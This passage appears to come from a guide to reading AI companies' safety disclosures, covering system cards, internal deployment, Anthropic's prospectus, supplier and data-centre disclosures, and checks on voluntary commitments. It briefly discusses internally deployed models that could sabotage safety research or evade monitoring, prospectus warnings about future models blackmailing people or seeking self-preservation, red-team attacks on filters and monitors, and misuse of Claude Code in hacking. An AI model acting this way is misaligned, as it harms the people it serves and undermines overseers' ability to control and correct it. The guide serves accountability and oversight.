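| Decision | That the company released the model, and when | Who approved the release, who objected, and what result would have stopped it |

The weakest part of this card is the step from the result to the decision. The model broke in twice, so it can do what the threshold describes, at least some of the time. The company can place it below the threshold only by assuming a minimum success rate that isn't in its framework. The company may have a good reason for that assumption, but a reader should ask whether it chose the rate before or after seeing the result.

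Two successes in 20 attempts can understate the risk, because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance of success, someone who tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The test was also so small that the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 32 per cent.

The threshold concerns what the model can do, while the filter limits what users can get it to do. A thief who stole the model could run it without the filter. A card that moves between claims about capability and claims about the filter without marking the change makes the model look less capable than it is, and the change is easy to miss on a first reading.

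A reporter could reasonably ask this company what success rate would have stopped the release and whether anyone outside the company tried to get past the filter, because neither answer would reveal how to attack a network.

System cards often give too little information about the tests they report. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies commonly report tests of their models' capabilities and risks but say little about their methods. Outsiders usually lack the detail to repeat the tests, and only some companies let outside evaluators examine a model before release.

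No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. A model may do well on test questions because it saw them in training. This would make it look more capable than it is in a test of dangerous knowledge, and could make it look safer than it is in a test of whether it refuses harmful requests.

### What the Transparency Index can tell a reader

The Index covers much more than safety tests. For the third edition, in 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which range from the data and computing used to build a model to its effects on society. For example, a company can earn a point by naming the five main sources for each type of training data it acquires.

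The average score was 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, how people use their models, and how that use affects the economy. A reader would need the last two to compare a company's tests with what happens after release.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did better and took the top three places. Their customers may demand more information before they buy.

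The average had been 58 in 2024. Some AI companies did become more secretive over the following year, but three changes make the two averages hard to compare.

- The researchers substantially revised the indicators for 2025 and added new ones on acquiring data, on usage and on monitoring. A company that published exactly the same information in both years could still have lost points.
- They scored a different set of companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI were all new, and all finished in the middle or bottom group.
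- They gathered information differently. In 2024 all 14 companies submitted reports on their own practices, and many disclosed new facts in them. In 2025 the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six of the 13, including Anthropic and Mistral.

Comparing each company with itself removes the second problem. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6, Anthropic's by 5 and Amazon's by 2. But the new indicators may explain part of any of these falls, and Mistral also stopped submitting a report.

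The best evidence of growing secrecy is that a company has stopped publishing something it used to publish. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed how much computing and energy its model used, and its carbon emissions, in 2024 but not in 2025. A reader can establish this by comparing two documents, without relying on a transparency index.

A high score does not mean that a company's models are safe. IBM could score 95 even if its model were dangerous, as long as it described the model thoroughly. The scores also date from before SB 53 took effect, so they cannot show whether the law has made companies more open.

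### Models that stay inside the company

Internal deployment is the largest gap in what developers publish. A model that is used only inside the company may never have a system card, and outside researchers cannot try it. Developers also give these models some of their most sensitive work, including research, programming, testing other models and producing training data.

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that an internally deployed model with goals its developer did not intend could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in the company's code or corrupt the training data of later models. The public might eventually use a product with a flaw that came from a model they had never heard of.

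The researchers propose that companies disclose four kinds of information. The first is what internal models can do compared with public ones, including their scores on tests of AI research skills. The second is what work the models do, and whether they run for minutes, hours or days without human direction. The third is what safeguards are in place and how the company has tried to defeat them. The fourth is who has access, which uses the company prohibits and how it reviews these rules. The proposal covers any model that does such work, even if the company also sells it.

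Because companies may find the whole list too much, Charnock and colleagues pick out four questions that they think would be useful to the public at little cost to the company:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
2. How do its internal models differ in ability from the ones it has released?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
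4. What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

The fourth question is especially useful because the answer includes a number that readers can follow over time. If the share fell from 90 per cent to 40 per cent in a year, they would know that AI was building its successors with much less supervision. The company could publish the number without revealing what any of the changes were.

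Charnock and colleagues recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's internal use changes significantly. The report could be a separate periodic risk report or part of a system card. They prefer a separate report because a company might go months without releasing anything while its internal use grows.

Some of this information is already public. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test its Mythos Preview model before wide internal use, and reported that the model made its staff four times as productive on average. OpenAI has described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. These disclosures show that companies can discuss internal models without obvious harm, but they still need careful reading. For example, to judge Anthropic's decision about wide internal use, a reader would need to know what the testers tried and what result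 would have prevented that use, as well as how long the test lasted.

Companies have reasons not to publish everything. Details of monitoring could help an attacker, or even the model itself, avoid detection. Figures on computing could reveal a company's plans and push competitors to speed up their own internal research. A company that has to publish what it finds may also choose to investigate less. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies address most of these problems by publishing general summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators.

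That is a sensible division, but it leaves the public with a summary it cannot check, as the researchers acknowledge. They think companies have little incentive to mislead, because others can use the documents that SB 53 requires as evidence against a false claim. This seems too optimistic, since the company writes those documents itself and a false claim would come to light only if someone else learned the truth.

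AI developers occasionally let outside researchers examine their internal systems. A researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. METR later published an assessment of internal risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave it access to their most capable internal models. A report of this kind is more useful to the public than a company's own summary of the same subject.

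California's review calls on developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would help to show how quickly they are shifting research from people to AI. However, this figure does not measure supervision, and it is close to the information that Charnock and colleagues consider commercially sensitive. The public might learn more from the share of changes that humans review, and disclosing that share might harm the companies less.

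### Incident posts

An incident post is often the only published account of how safeguards performed against a real attacker. Anthropic, for example, has said that in September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code programming tool to try to break into about 30 targets. A few of the attempts succeeded.

Readers of such an account can separate what the company observed from what it concluded. Anthropic could see in its own records what the hackers asked Claude to do. Its view that they worked for the Chinese state is a judgement, and readers would need evidence from elsewhere to test it. The victims could confirm whether a break-in took place, but many victims of break-ins prefer not to discuss them.

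A good post about an incident also gives the dates when it began, when the company noticed it and when the company told those affected. A long gap between the first two suggests weak monitoring. If the company learned of the incident from somebody else, its monitoring may have missed it.

Readers can then compare the post with the system card. If the company claimed in the card that a safeguard would stop this kind of misuse, the post should explain why the safeguard failed. A post that lists improvements but never mentions the earlier claim leaves out information that would help readers judge the next card.

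### What Anthropic's prospectus added

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the company raised $81.3 billion in the largest public offering on record. Before selling shares to the public, an American company must file a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main part of the S-1 is the prospectus, which includes a section on "risk factors", the things that could hurt the business.

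Investors can sue over materially false or misleading statements in a prospectus. The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that most coverage of Anthropic's filing overlooked this. Warning about catastrophe had helped Anthropic stand out as the careful company, but in a prospectus those warnings became statements to investors for which it could be held legally liable.

Liability makes the filing better evidence than a blog post, but it mainly discourages companies from leaving out risks or playing them down. A company is much less likely to get into trouble for including a risk that never materialises, so lawyers tend to include everything. Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Readers can therefore infer little from a risk's presence in the list about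 how likely the company thinks it is.

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not ruled on the document's accuracy or adequacy. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June but did not release the public version until 26 October, which left the public only 24 days to read it before trading began (Anthropic, 2026).

The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing fills 93 of 335 pages and runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic describes its decisions on whether a model is safe enough to release as judgement calls. Anthropic also says it cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will recognise every capability it ought to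 restrict. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes a warning that some capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". Readers should keep these admissions in mind when they see a confident conclusion in one of Anthropic's system cards.

The filing also touches on internal deployment. Anthropic says progress could outpace its ability to evaluate and safeguard new models now that AI contributes to its research, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. CBS News adds that models could pass their flaws on to later ones in ways that are hard to detect. Charnock and colleagues describe the same dangers, which Anthropic has now acknowledged in a document that investors can sue over. But the warnings contain none of the figures the researchers ask for, such as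 how much of the work people still review.

Most of the warnings are about what could happen. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* points out that Anthropic's remarks about blackmail and self-preservation were warnings about future systems, and that Anthropic did not say Claude behaves this way today. A headline that treats them as a confession is wrong. The passages about past events, such as the hacking campaign of September 2025, are better evidence and much easier to check.

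Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic says little about the risks to everyone else, and wants a second prospectus for the public. He has a point. The public needs to know how likely a disaster is and what the company is doing to prevent it. A company can leave that out and still tell investors what they need to know, which is whether a disaster would reduce the value of their shares.

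The financial and governance sections may be more useful to that second reader than the warnings. By the time of its amended filing on 2 November, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Almost $70 billion of this falls due within 12 months, roughly what the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the offering, so it could afford to delay a product, but commitments of this size give it a strong reason not to.

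The filing also shows who could order a delay. The seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, so ordinary shareholders cannot outvote them. Four of the seven directors are elected by a trust that Anthropic created to help balance profit against its public mission, and whose members have no financial stake in the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees acting together could overrule the trust. The trust may be a real check on the company, but that would not make it an independent safety regulator.

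On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that he also said the company would not bend to business or political pressure. But Mowshowitz had read the filing to mean that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. By his reading, the company also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research.

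The two positions are compatible, since a company could hold back one unsafe model without slowing its overall work. Amodei's statement is still only a promise, but readers can track it through the quarterly and annual reports that Anthropic must file as a listed company. If Anthropic delays an important model for safety reasons, investors will want to know what the delay cost, and the explanation may well appear in those reports before it appears in a system card.

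## What cloud, chip and data-centre companies disclose

Nearly all of Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments will go to companies that supply computing. These suppliers have information, such as how much computing a developer used and when, that could confirm or contradict what the developer publishes. SB 53 places no requirements on them unless they also train frontier models. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who rented enough computing to train a very powerful model, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

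Each kind of supplier sees a different part of the risk:

| Supplier | What it can see or limit | What it publishes | What only customers see | What it does not usually report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Who receives the hardware | Sales by region, descriptions of its compliance work | Terms of sale, data on the customer's own chips | Where its chips are now, which buyers it turned away |
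| Cloud company | Who rents large amounts of computing, and some signs of what for | Acceptable use policy, short audit summaries, selected accounts of misuse | Full security audit reports | How many large customers it checked, refused or suspended |
| Data-centre operator | Physical security, power and cooling | General descriptions of security, energy and water figures | Audit results for guards, locks and access | Security failures at a particular site, whose models run there |
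| Model host | What people upload, and attacks on the host | Content rules, results of malware scans, some incident posts | Audit reports, logs of private accounts | How many models it removed because they were dangerous |

### Developer documents and supplier documents

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia train their own models as well as supplying other developers. As developers, they have published safety frameworks: Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, Google's Frontier Safety Framework and Nvidia's Frontier AI Risk Assessment. Stelling and colleagues graded all four companies on these documents.

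Each framework covers the models that the company itself develops. If a start-up rents Amazon's machines to train its own model, Amazon's framework doesn't describe what checks Amazon made on the start-up. Microsoft's annual Responsible AI Transparency Report needs particularly careful reading because it covers both how Microsoft builds its own products and what tools it offers customers, and offering a safety tool is much less than checking whether the customer uses it.

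The two roles can also conflict. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so each would lose both revenue and investment value if it cut off a developer it had backed but considered reckless.

### What cloud companies reveal about their customers

The AWS Acceptable Use Policy, from Amazon's cloud business, bans illegal activity, serious harm to others and attacks on computer systems. Amazon may investigate customers and block their access. Google Cloud and Microsoft publish similar rules. The companies don't regularly publish figures on how they enforce these rules against customers who rent enough computing to train a large model.

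Cloud providers have better evidence on security, but keep most of it for customers. An outside audit firm tests a provider's controls over several months and writes a detailed SOC 2 report. Amazon distributes its reports through AWS Artifact, Microsoft through its Service Trust Portal and Google through its Compliance Reports Manager, generally under confidentiality terms. The public can read a shorter version, the SOC 3 report, which gives the auditor's opinion but leaves out the individual tests, including any that failed. Even the full report deals with the security of the service, so a provider could get a clean report while a customer used the service to develop a cyberweapon.

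A case from 2025 shows unusually clearly what a cloud company can find out about a customer. In August *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. In September Microsoft said that it had found evidence for parts of the story and had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. It had relied on its own business records, including how much storage the unit used, and had not read the unit's data. These records were enough to support action, but Microsoft examined them closely only after journalists had reported what the unit was storing.

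Court papers can provide similar evidence. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group for using stolen customer credentials to get round the safeguards on its AI services, and it later named several of the people it accused. Such cases show that cloud companies sometimes act against misuse, but outsiders can't tell how often the companies miss it.

### Rules on identifying cloud customers

The United States has no general rule that makes cloud companies identify their customers. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers (Justia, 2024). Providers would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer might be training a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

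The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, supported the proposal's aim but objected to its method. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* pointed out that providers would have to ask Americans for documents too, to establish who was foreign. It also argued that the Stored Communications Act, a privacy law, prohibits some of the disclosures. The proposal seems to have stalled, as Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no step after the consultation closed in April 2024.

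The government has since gone further through export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs them, had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in another country. On 19 November 2026, BIS published a rule to restrict such rentals.

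Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip power. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, counts for about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 H100s would reach the limit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit notably low.

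Suppliers must also find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't say, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule reaches beyond the direct customer, so it also covers a company elsewhere that trains a model on behalf of a Chinese firm. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days from publication to obtain a licence.

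This customer identification serves a single purpose. It mainly covers where a customer is based and how much it rents, with little about what it is building. The rule would not apply to an American or European company that rented ten times as much to train a model with poor safeguards, unless that company was working for one in a restricted country.

The public will not normally see the results, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to withhold licence applications and related information unless it decides that releasing them is in the national interest. Comments on the new rule, due in mid-January 2027, are more likely to become public, since agencies normally post them online. A cloud company that complains about the burden of checking customers may have to explain how it checks them now.

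The rule could still change. BIS had previously supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but it has not become law. WilmerHale therefore thinks it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for everything in the rule. A separate proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), an article by the news agency IANS.

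### Tracking chips

Sales figures are a poor guide to where chips end up. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributes 18 per cent of its revenue to Singapore, but says that goods shipped there made up less than 2 per cent of the total. It explains that customers were using Singapore to handle their invoices.

Nvidia now has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that can help locate chips. In its documentation, Nvidia presents it as a way to monitor chips' health and predict failures. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, explains that customers install software that sends data, including each chip's location, to a system run by Nvidia. The software can't switch a chip off. It was also optional at first, which made it weak against smuggling because a smuggler wouldn't install it.

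On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the software at "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. This would let Nvidia verify the identity and location of their chips during BIS inspections. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, and that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose. Nvidia sells millions of data-centre chips a year, so 100,000 is a small part of the total.

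Even when Nvidia has checked, outsiders have to take its word for the result. American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, over suspected diversion of chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had studied Megaspeed's use of its chips and "counted every one". A published count with dates and sites, confirmed by someone other than Nvidia, would be much stronger evidence.

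The Chip Security Act would turn some of this into law. A House committee approved a version by 42 votes to none in March 2026, but ZDNet Korea (2026) reported that this version did not make location tracking compulsory. The text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism and lets it choose among several, including periodic inspections. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that smugglers could move chips before an inspection they knew was coming. The point is sound, though the department could make its inspections unannounced.

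The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, but Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes his account easier to believe.

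In early December congressional leaders agreed to put the bill into the annual defence legislation, which Congress has not yet passed. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bill is set to require either location tracking or a way to monitor inventory for advanced chips sent abroad. Companies would report to the Commerce Department, so the public is unlikely to learn where the chips are. Congress could ask for yearly totals of chips checked, chips missing and cases referred for prosecution, which would not reveal any customer's location. None of this would show what anyone was using the chips to train.

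### What model hosts check

Hugging Face publishes more about individual files than the other suppliers do. It scans user-uploaded files for malware and for hidden code that could run when somebody opens a model, and it displays warnings beside the files for anyone to see. In April 2025, Hugging Face and Protect AI, a security company, reported that Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions and flagged about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models.

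These are records of use, but they concern attacks on the person who downloads a model. A model stripped of its safeguards could pass every scan and still help anyone write malware. Hugging Face's Content Policy lets it remove harmful material, but its public documents contain no comparable count of models removed for what they can do. The host can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

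Cloud companies can see more when they run a model for the customer. Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for using models from several developers, describes automated checks for abuse but doesn't give the number of cases they find.

Hosting companies are also targets for attackers. Hugging Face deserves some credit for being the one to disclose its July 2026 intrusion, since a company that hid its breaches would have a cleaner public record.

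### How a data centre arrives in a town

Most people will never read a safety framework, but they may well find out that a company wants to build a data centre near their home. They often find out late, because local officials have signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) with the developer.

In October 2023, five officials of Farmington, Minnesota, signed a three-page agreement with Tract, a data-centre site developer. Residents learned of the plan more than six months later. Tract wanted to build about a dozen buildings with 2.5 million square feet of space, as close as 250 feet to homes. By January 2025, neither Tract nor the city had named the company that would use them.

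The Minnesota Star Tribune obtained the agreement through a public records request and reported on it in *Farmington residents couldn’t get answers about a proposed data center* (2025). The agreement barred the officials from sharing whatever Tract considered confidential, including discussions of utility capacity. Neighbours would have needed that information to ask about their water supply or electricity bills. The city's economic development director said such agreements were fairly common and that this one was meant to comply with the state's records law. Don Gemberling, of the Minnesota Coalition on Government Information, replied that government data in Minnesota is public unless state or federal law protects it, and that a contract is not such a law. The agreement still allowed Tract to seek a court order to stop information from being released.

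Farmington was not unusual. Researchers at the University of Mary Washington found NDAs in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities that had a data centre or a proposal for one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments*. The agreements often cover a project's size and its energy and water demand, Uphaus reports in *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies*. In one Virginia county, even the company's name was blacked out.

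At least five state senators also signed NDAs for what became a $3.6 billion project in Rapides Parish, Louisiana, according to WLRN's *NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals* (2026). Officials there say they could not compete for investment without NDAs, but West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, won a data centre without signing one.

Some governments and companies have begun to restrict the use of non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) for data-centre projects. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, banned them at the agencies he oversees in August 2026, and legislators in several other states have introduced bills against them. Microsoft promised in March to stop using them with local governments, as did Amazon in October and OpenAI in November. Saxena (2026) notes in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* that these promises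 do not always cover agreements signed by partners or contractors. One OpenAI project in Wisconsin still depends on two such agreements. A resident should therefore ask whether any company involved, including the one that bought the land, has signed an NDA.

### Energy and water figures

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report annually on their operations, including energy use, water use and the reuse of waste heat. Centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. The directive requires operators to publish this information, except for trade secrets. However, the Commission's 2024 rules keep each site's entries in the central European database confidential, so the public sees only combined figures, which do not separate AI from other computing. Residents can use these figures to learn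 how much water data centres use across a country, but usually not how much a nearby centre will use.

American rules vary by state, and the public never sees some of what companies disclose. A 2025 Texas law, SB 6, requires large new electricity users, generally those needing 75 megawatts or more, to tell the utility whether they have made similar requests for power elsewhere. This helps the utility spot projects that may never be built. The same year, California's legislature passed AB 93, which would have made data centres report their water use to their water suppliers, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. In September 2026 he signed other bills that included protections for people living near data centres, according to CalMatters.

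Companies publish some figures voluntarily. Google's environmental reports give water use for many individual sites. Amazon has reported litres of water per kilowatt-hour, which helps people compare efficiency but not work out how much water a site needs. Local records can provide that total. The city of The Dalles, in Oregon, went to court to keep Google's water use there secret from a newspaper, then gave up in 2022. The records showed that Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water.

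Environmental figures from cloud, chip and data-centre companies are easier to find than anything on AI safety. Companies that publish them deserve credit, but figures on power and water use don't show how well a company protects models from theft or prevents customers from training dangerous ones. A sustainability report is therefore not an answer to a question about misuse.

### Questions to ask

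A reporter or resident can ask a provider or a planning authority these questions. It is best to ask an authority for documents as well as answers, because records laws generally give a right to the documents.

| Ask | Question | Can the public record answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | What share of the chips you sell abroad can you locate, and who checks? | Barely. Nvidia has given the number its software covers, but not the share. |
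| Cloud company | How much computing can a customer rent before you check who it is and what it is doing? | Rarely. The usage policy is public, but internal limits usually are not. |
| Cloud company | How many customers did you suspend for misusing AI last year, and who spotted the misuse? | No, apart from a few cases in company posts, court papers and the press. |
| Data-centre operator | Did an outside auditor test security at this site, and did any test fail? | Partly. A public summary may list the site, but not the failed tests. |
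| Model host | What do you scan for, and how many models have you removed as dangerous? | The first half, in Hugging Face's case. |
| Planning authority | Who signed an NDA, with which company and on what date? | Often, through a records request. |
| Planning authority | How much power and water will the site need at its peak, and who pays for new lines and pipes? | Sometimes, in permits, utility filings and council papers. |
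| Planning authority | What tax breaks has anyone offered, and when will the public be able to comment? | Usually, but sometimes only after officials have negotiated the deal. |

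## How to check a safety promise against the public record

Companies and governments often answer questions about AI risk with promises. Anyone with a web browser can check these, but people tend to read a promise strictly if they distrust the company and to accept almost any related activity as proof if they admire it. It helps to decide what would count as keeping a promise before looking at the evidence.

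### Six steps

1. Save the exact wording and its date. Put a copy in a public archive such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, so that nobody has to take your word for what the page contained. Keep qualifying phrases such as "where appropriate", because the company or government may rely on them later.
2. Split the promise into indicators, which are yes-or-no questions that evidence can answer. A promise to test models and share the results with governments contains at least two.
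3. Decide what evidence would count as a yes, what would count as a breach, and by what date.
4. Search what the company or government has published itself, then official filings, court papers and the press. Keep a note of searches that found nothing.
5. Ask for comment. Quote the wording, put each indicator separately, and request a document as well as an assurance.
6. Report what you found separately from what you could not establish.

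Asking a company for comment can change the result of a check. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The update scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. In its safety framework, Google promises an evaluation when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that asked Google whether it had published an evaluation of the update. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that a spokesperson first said the evaluations of the older model applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had done further evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

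After the second answer, a reporter could accurately write that Google says it ran new tests and that outsiders cannot check this. A reporter who stopped after the first answer might have written that Google ran none. The promise, as Gallagher quotes it, was to evaluate the model, not necessarily to publish the results.

It also helps to settle the possible findings in advance:

| Finding | When to use it | Wording that fits |
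|---|---|---|
| Kept | The evidence meets the standard you set | "The company published the report it promised." |
| Broken | The record shows conduct that the wording rules out | "The company released the model although its score was over the limit." |
| Disputed | The two sides read the wording differently | "The company says the rule did not apply to this model." |
| No public evidence | A proper search found nothing either way | "We found no public evidence that the company had done this by 31 December." |
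| Changed | The company or government withdrew or rewrote the promise | "The company dropped the promise in February and gave these reasons." |
| Too early | The deadline has not passed | "The government has until the next election to introduce the bill." |

### The White House commitments of 2023

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Apple joined them in July 2024. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept these commitments.

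Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, and scored every company on each one, giving 480 scores. A company got one point if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Two researchers scored every item separately and had to supply a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

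Vague wording caused many of the disagreements. The companies had promised, for example, to protect children, and nobody had specified how. The researchers therefore had to decide what each phrase would require in practice:

| Promise | What the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Empower trust and safety teams | A named team with adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks | Two companies passed, Google and Inflection |
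| Share information with government | Information that was not already public, for example through an agreement giving official testers access to models | Two passed, Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Include AI in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws | Rules that clearly cover the company's AI systems | Salesforce failed because its rules did not specify this |
| Help citizens understand AI | Support for initiatives on what the technology can do, its limits and its effects | Nobody passed |

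Wang and colleagues refined these criteria while scoring. That is understandable in a first attempt, but it is weaker than fixing the criteria beforehand, because the results can influence them. The researchers published all 480 scores with their reasons, so anyone who thinks a criterion was unfair can apply a different one.

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with four. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

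Anyone who quotes a score from the study should say which version it comes from. The average score is 52.3 per cent in the first version. In the published version, Wang and colleagues give 54 per cent in the abstract and 53.3 per cent in the body, while the journal's web page for the paper still lists 52 per cent. These differences hardly matter for the average, but some individual companies' scores changed more. Microsoft's, for instance, fell from 83 to 73 per cent between versions.

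The lowest average was for protecting model weights from theft. The published abstract gives it as 17 per cent and the body as 22.9, but only the lower figure is possible. Eleven companies scored zero, and none of the other five met more than two of the three indicators. Even if all five had met two, the average would be below 21 per cent.

### What a zero means

An AI company may have scored zero because it did nothing to protect its models, because it acted without publishing anything, or because the researchers missed the document. The study therefore doesn't show that the 11 companies with that score leave their models unprotected. Wang and colleagues reviewed hundreds of documents, but they warn that companies often withdraw pages or bury them deep in their websites. Companies also have a good reason not to describe their defences in detail. Some of the 11 did little model development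 of their own, so they had less to protect.

One of OpenAI's zeros was for a programme to detect insider threats, meaning staff who might steal or leak a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) lists insider-risk programmes among the company's security measures. This doesn't prove that OpenAI had such a programme in December 2024, but one published sentence might have earned it partial credit.

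Two of the other points OpenAI missed are more damaging. They were for reporting its models' limitations and suitable uses, and both belong to the one commitment that was itself a promise to publish. A company can keep a promise to protect something without leaving evidence that outsiders can find, but it can't keep a promise to publish that way. If the report is missing, the company has broken its promise, unless the researchers set the bar too high or overlooked a page.

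High scores also need careful checking. Fourteen companies got the full score for marking AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they didn't make models that produce either. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

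The study relied only on published documents and did not question the companies. *MIT Technology Review* had asked the seven original signatories in 2024 how they had kept each commitment, and six replied. Wang and colleagues say that their findings largely agree with the magazine's, and they recommend that companies publish a progress report, perhaps six months after making a promise. Anthropic already had a web page that listed its commitments and matched them to its actions.

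### Edits that nobody announces

That kind of page can be edited or taken down without notice, so outsiders need a saved copy to question a change. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had removed several of the White House commitments from its website without an announcement, a change the Midas Project had spotted. The edit did not show that Anthropic had abandoned the commitments. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them and would add a section showing how its work matched them.

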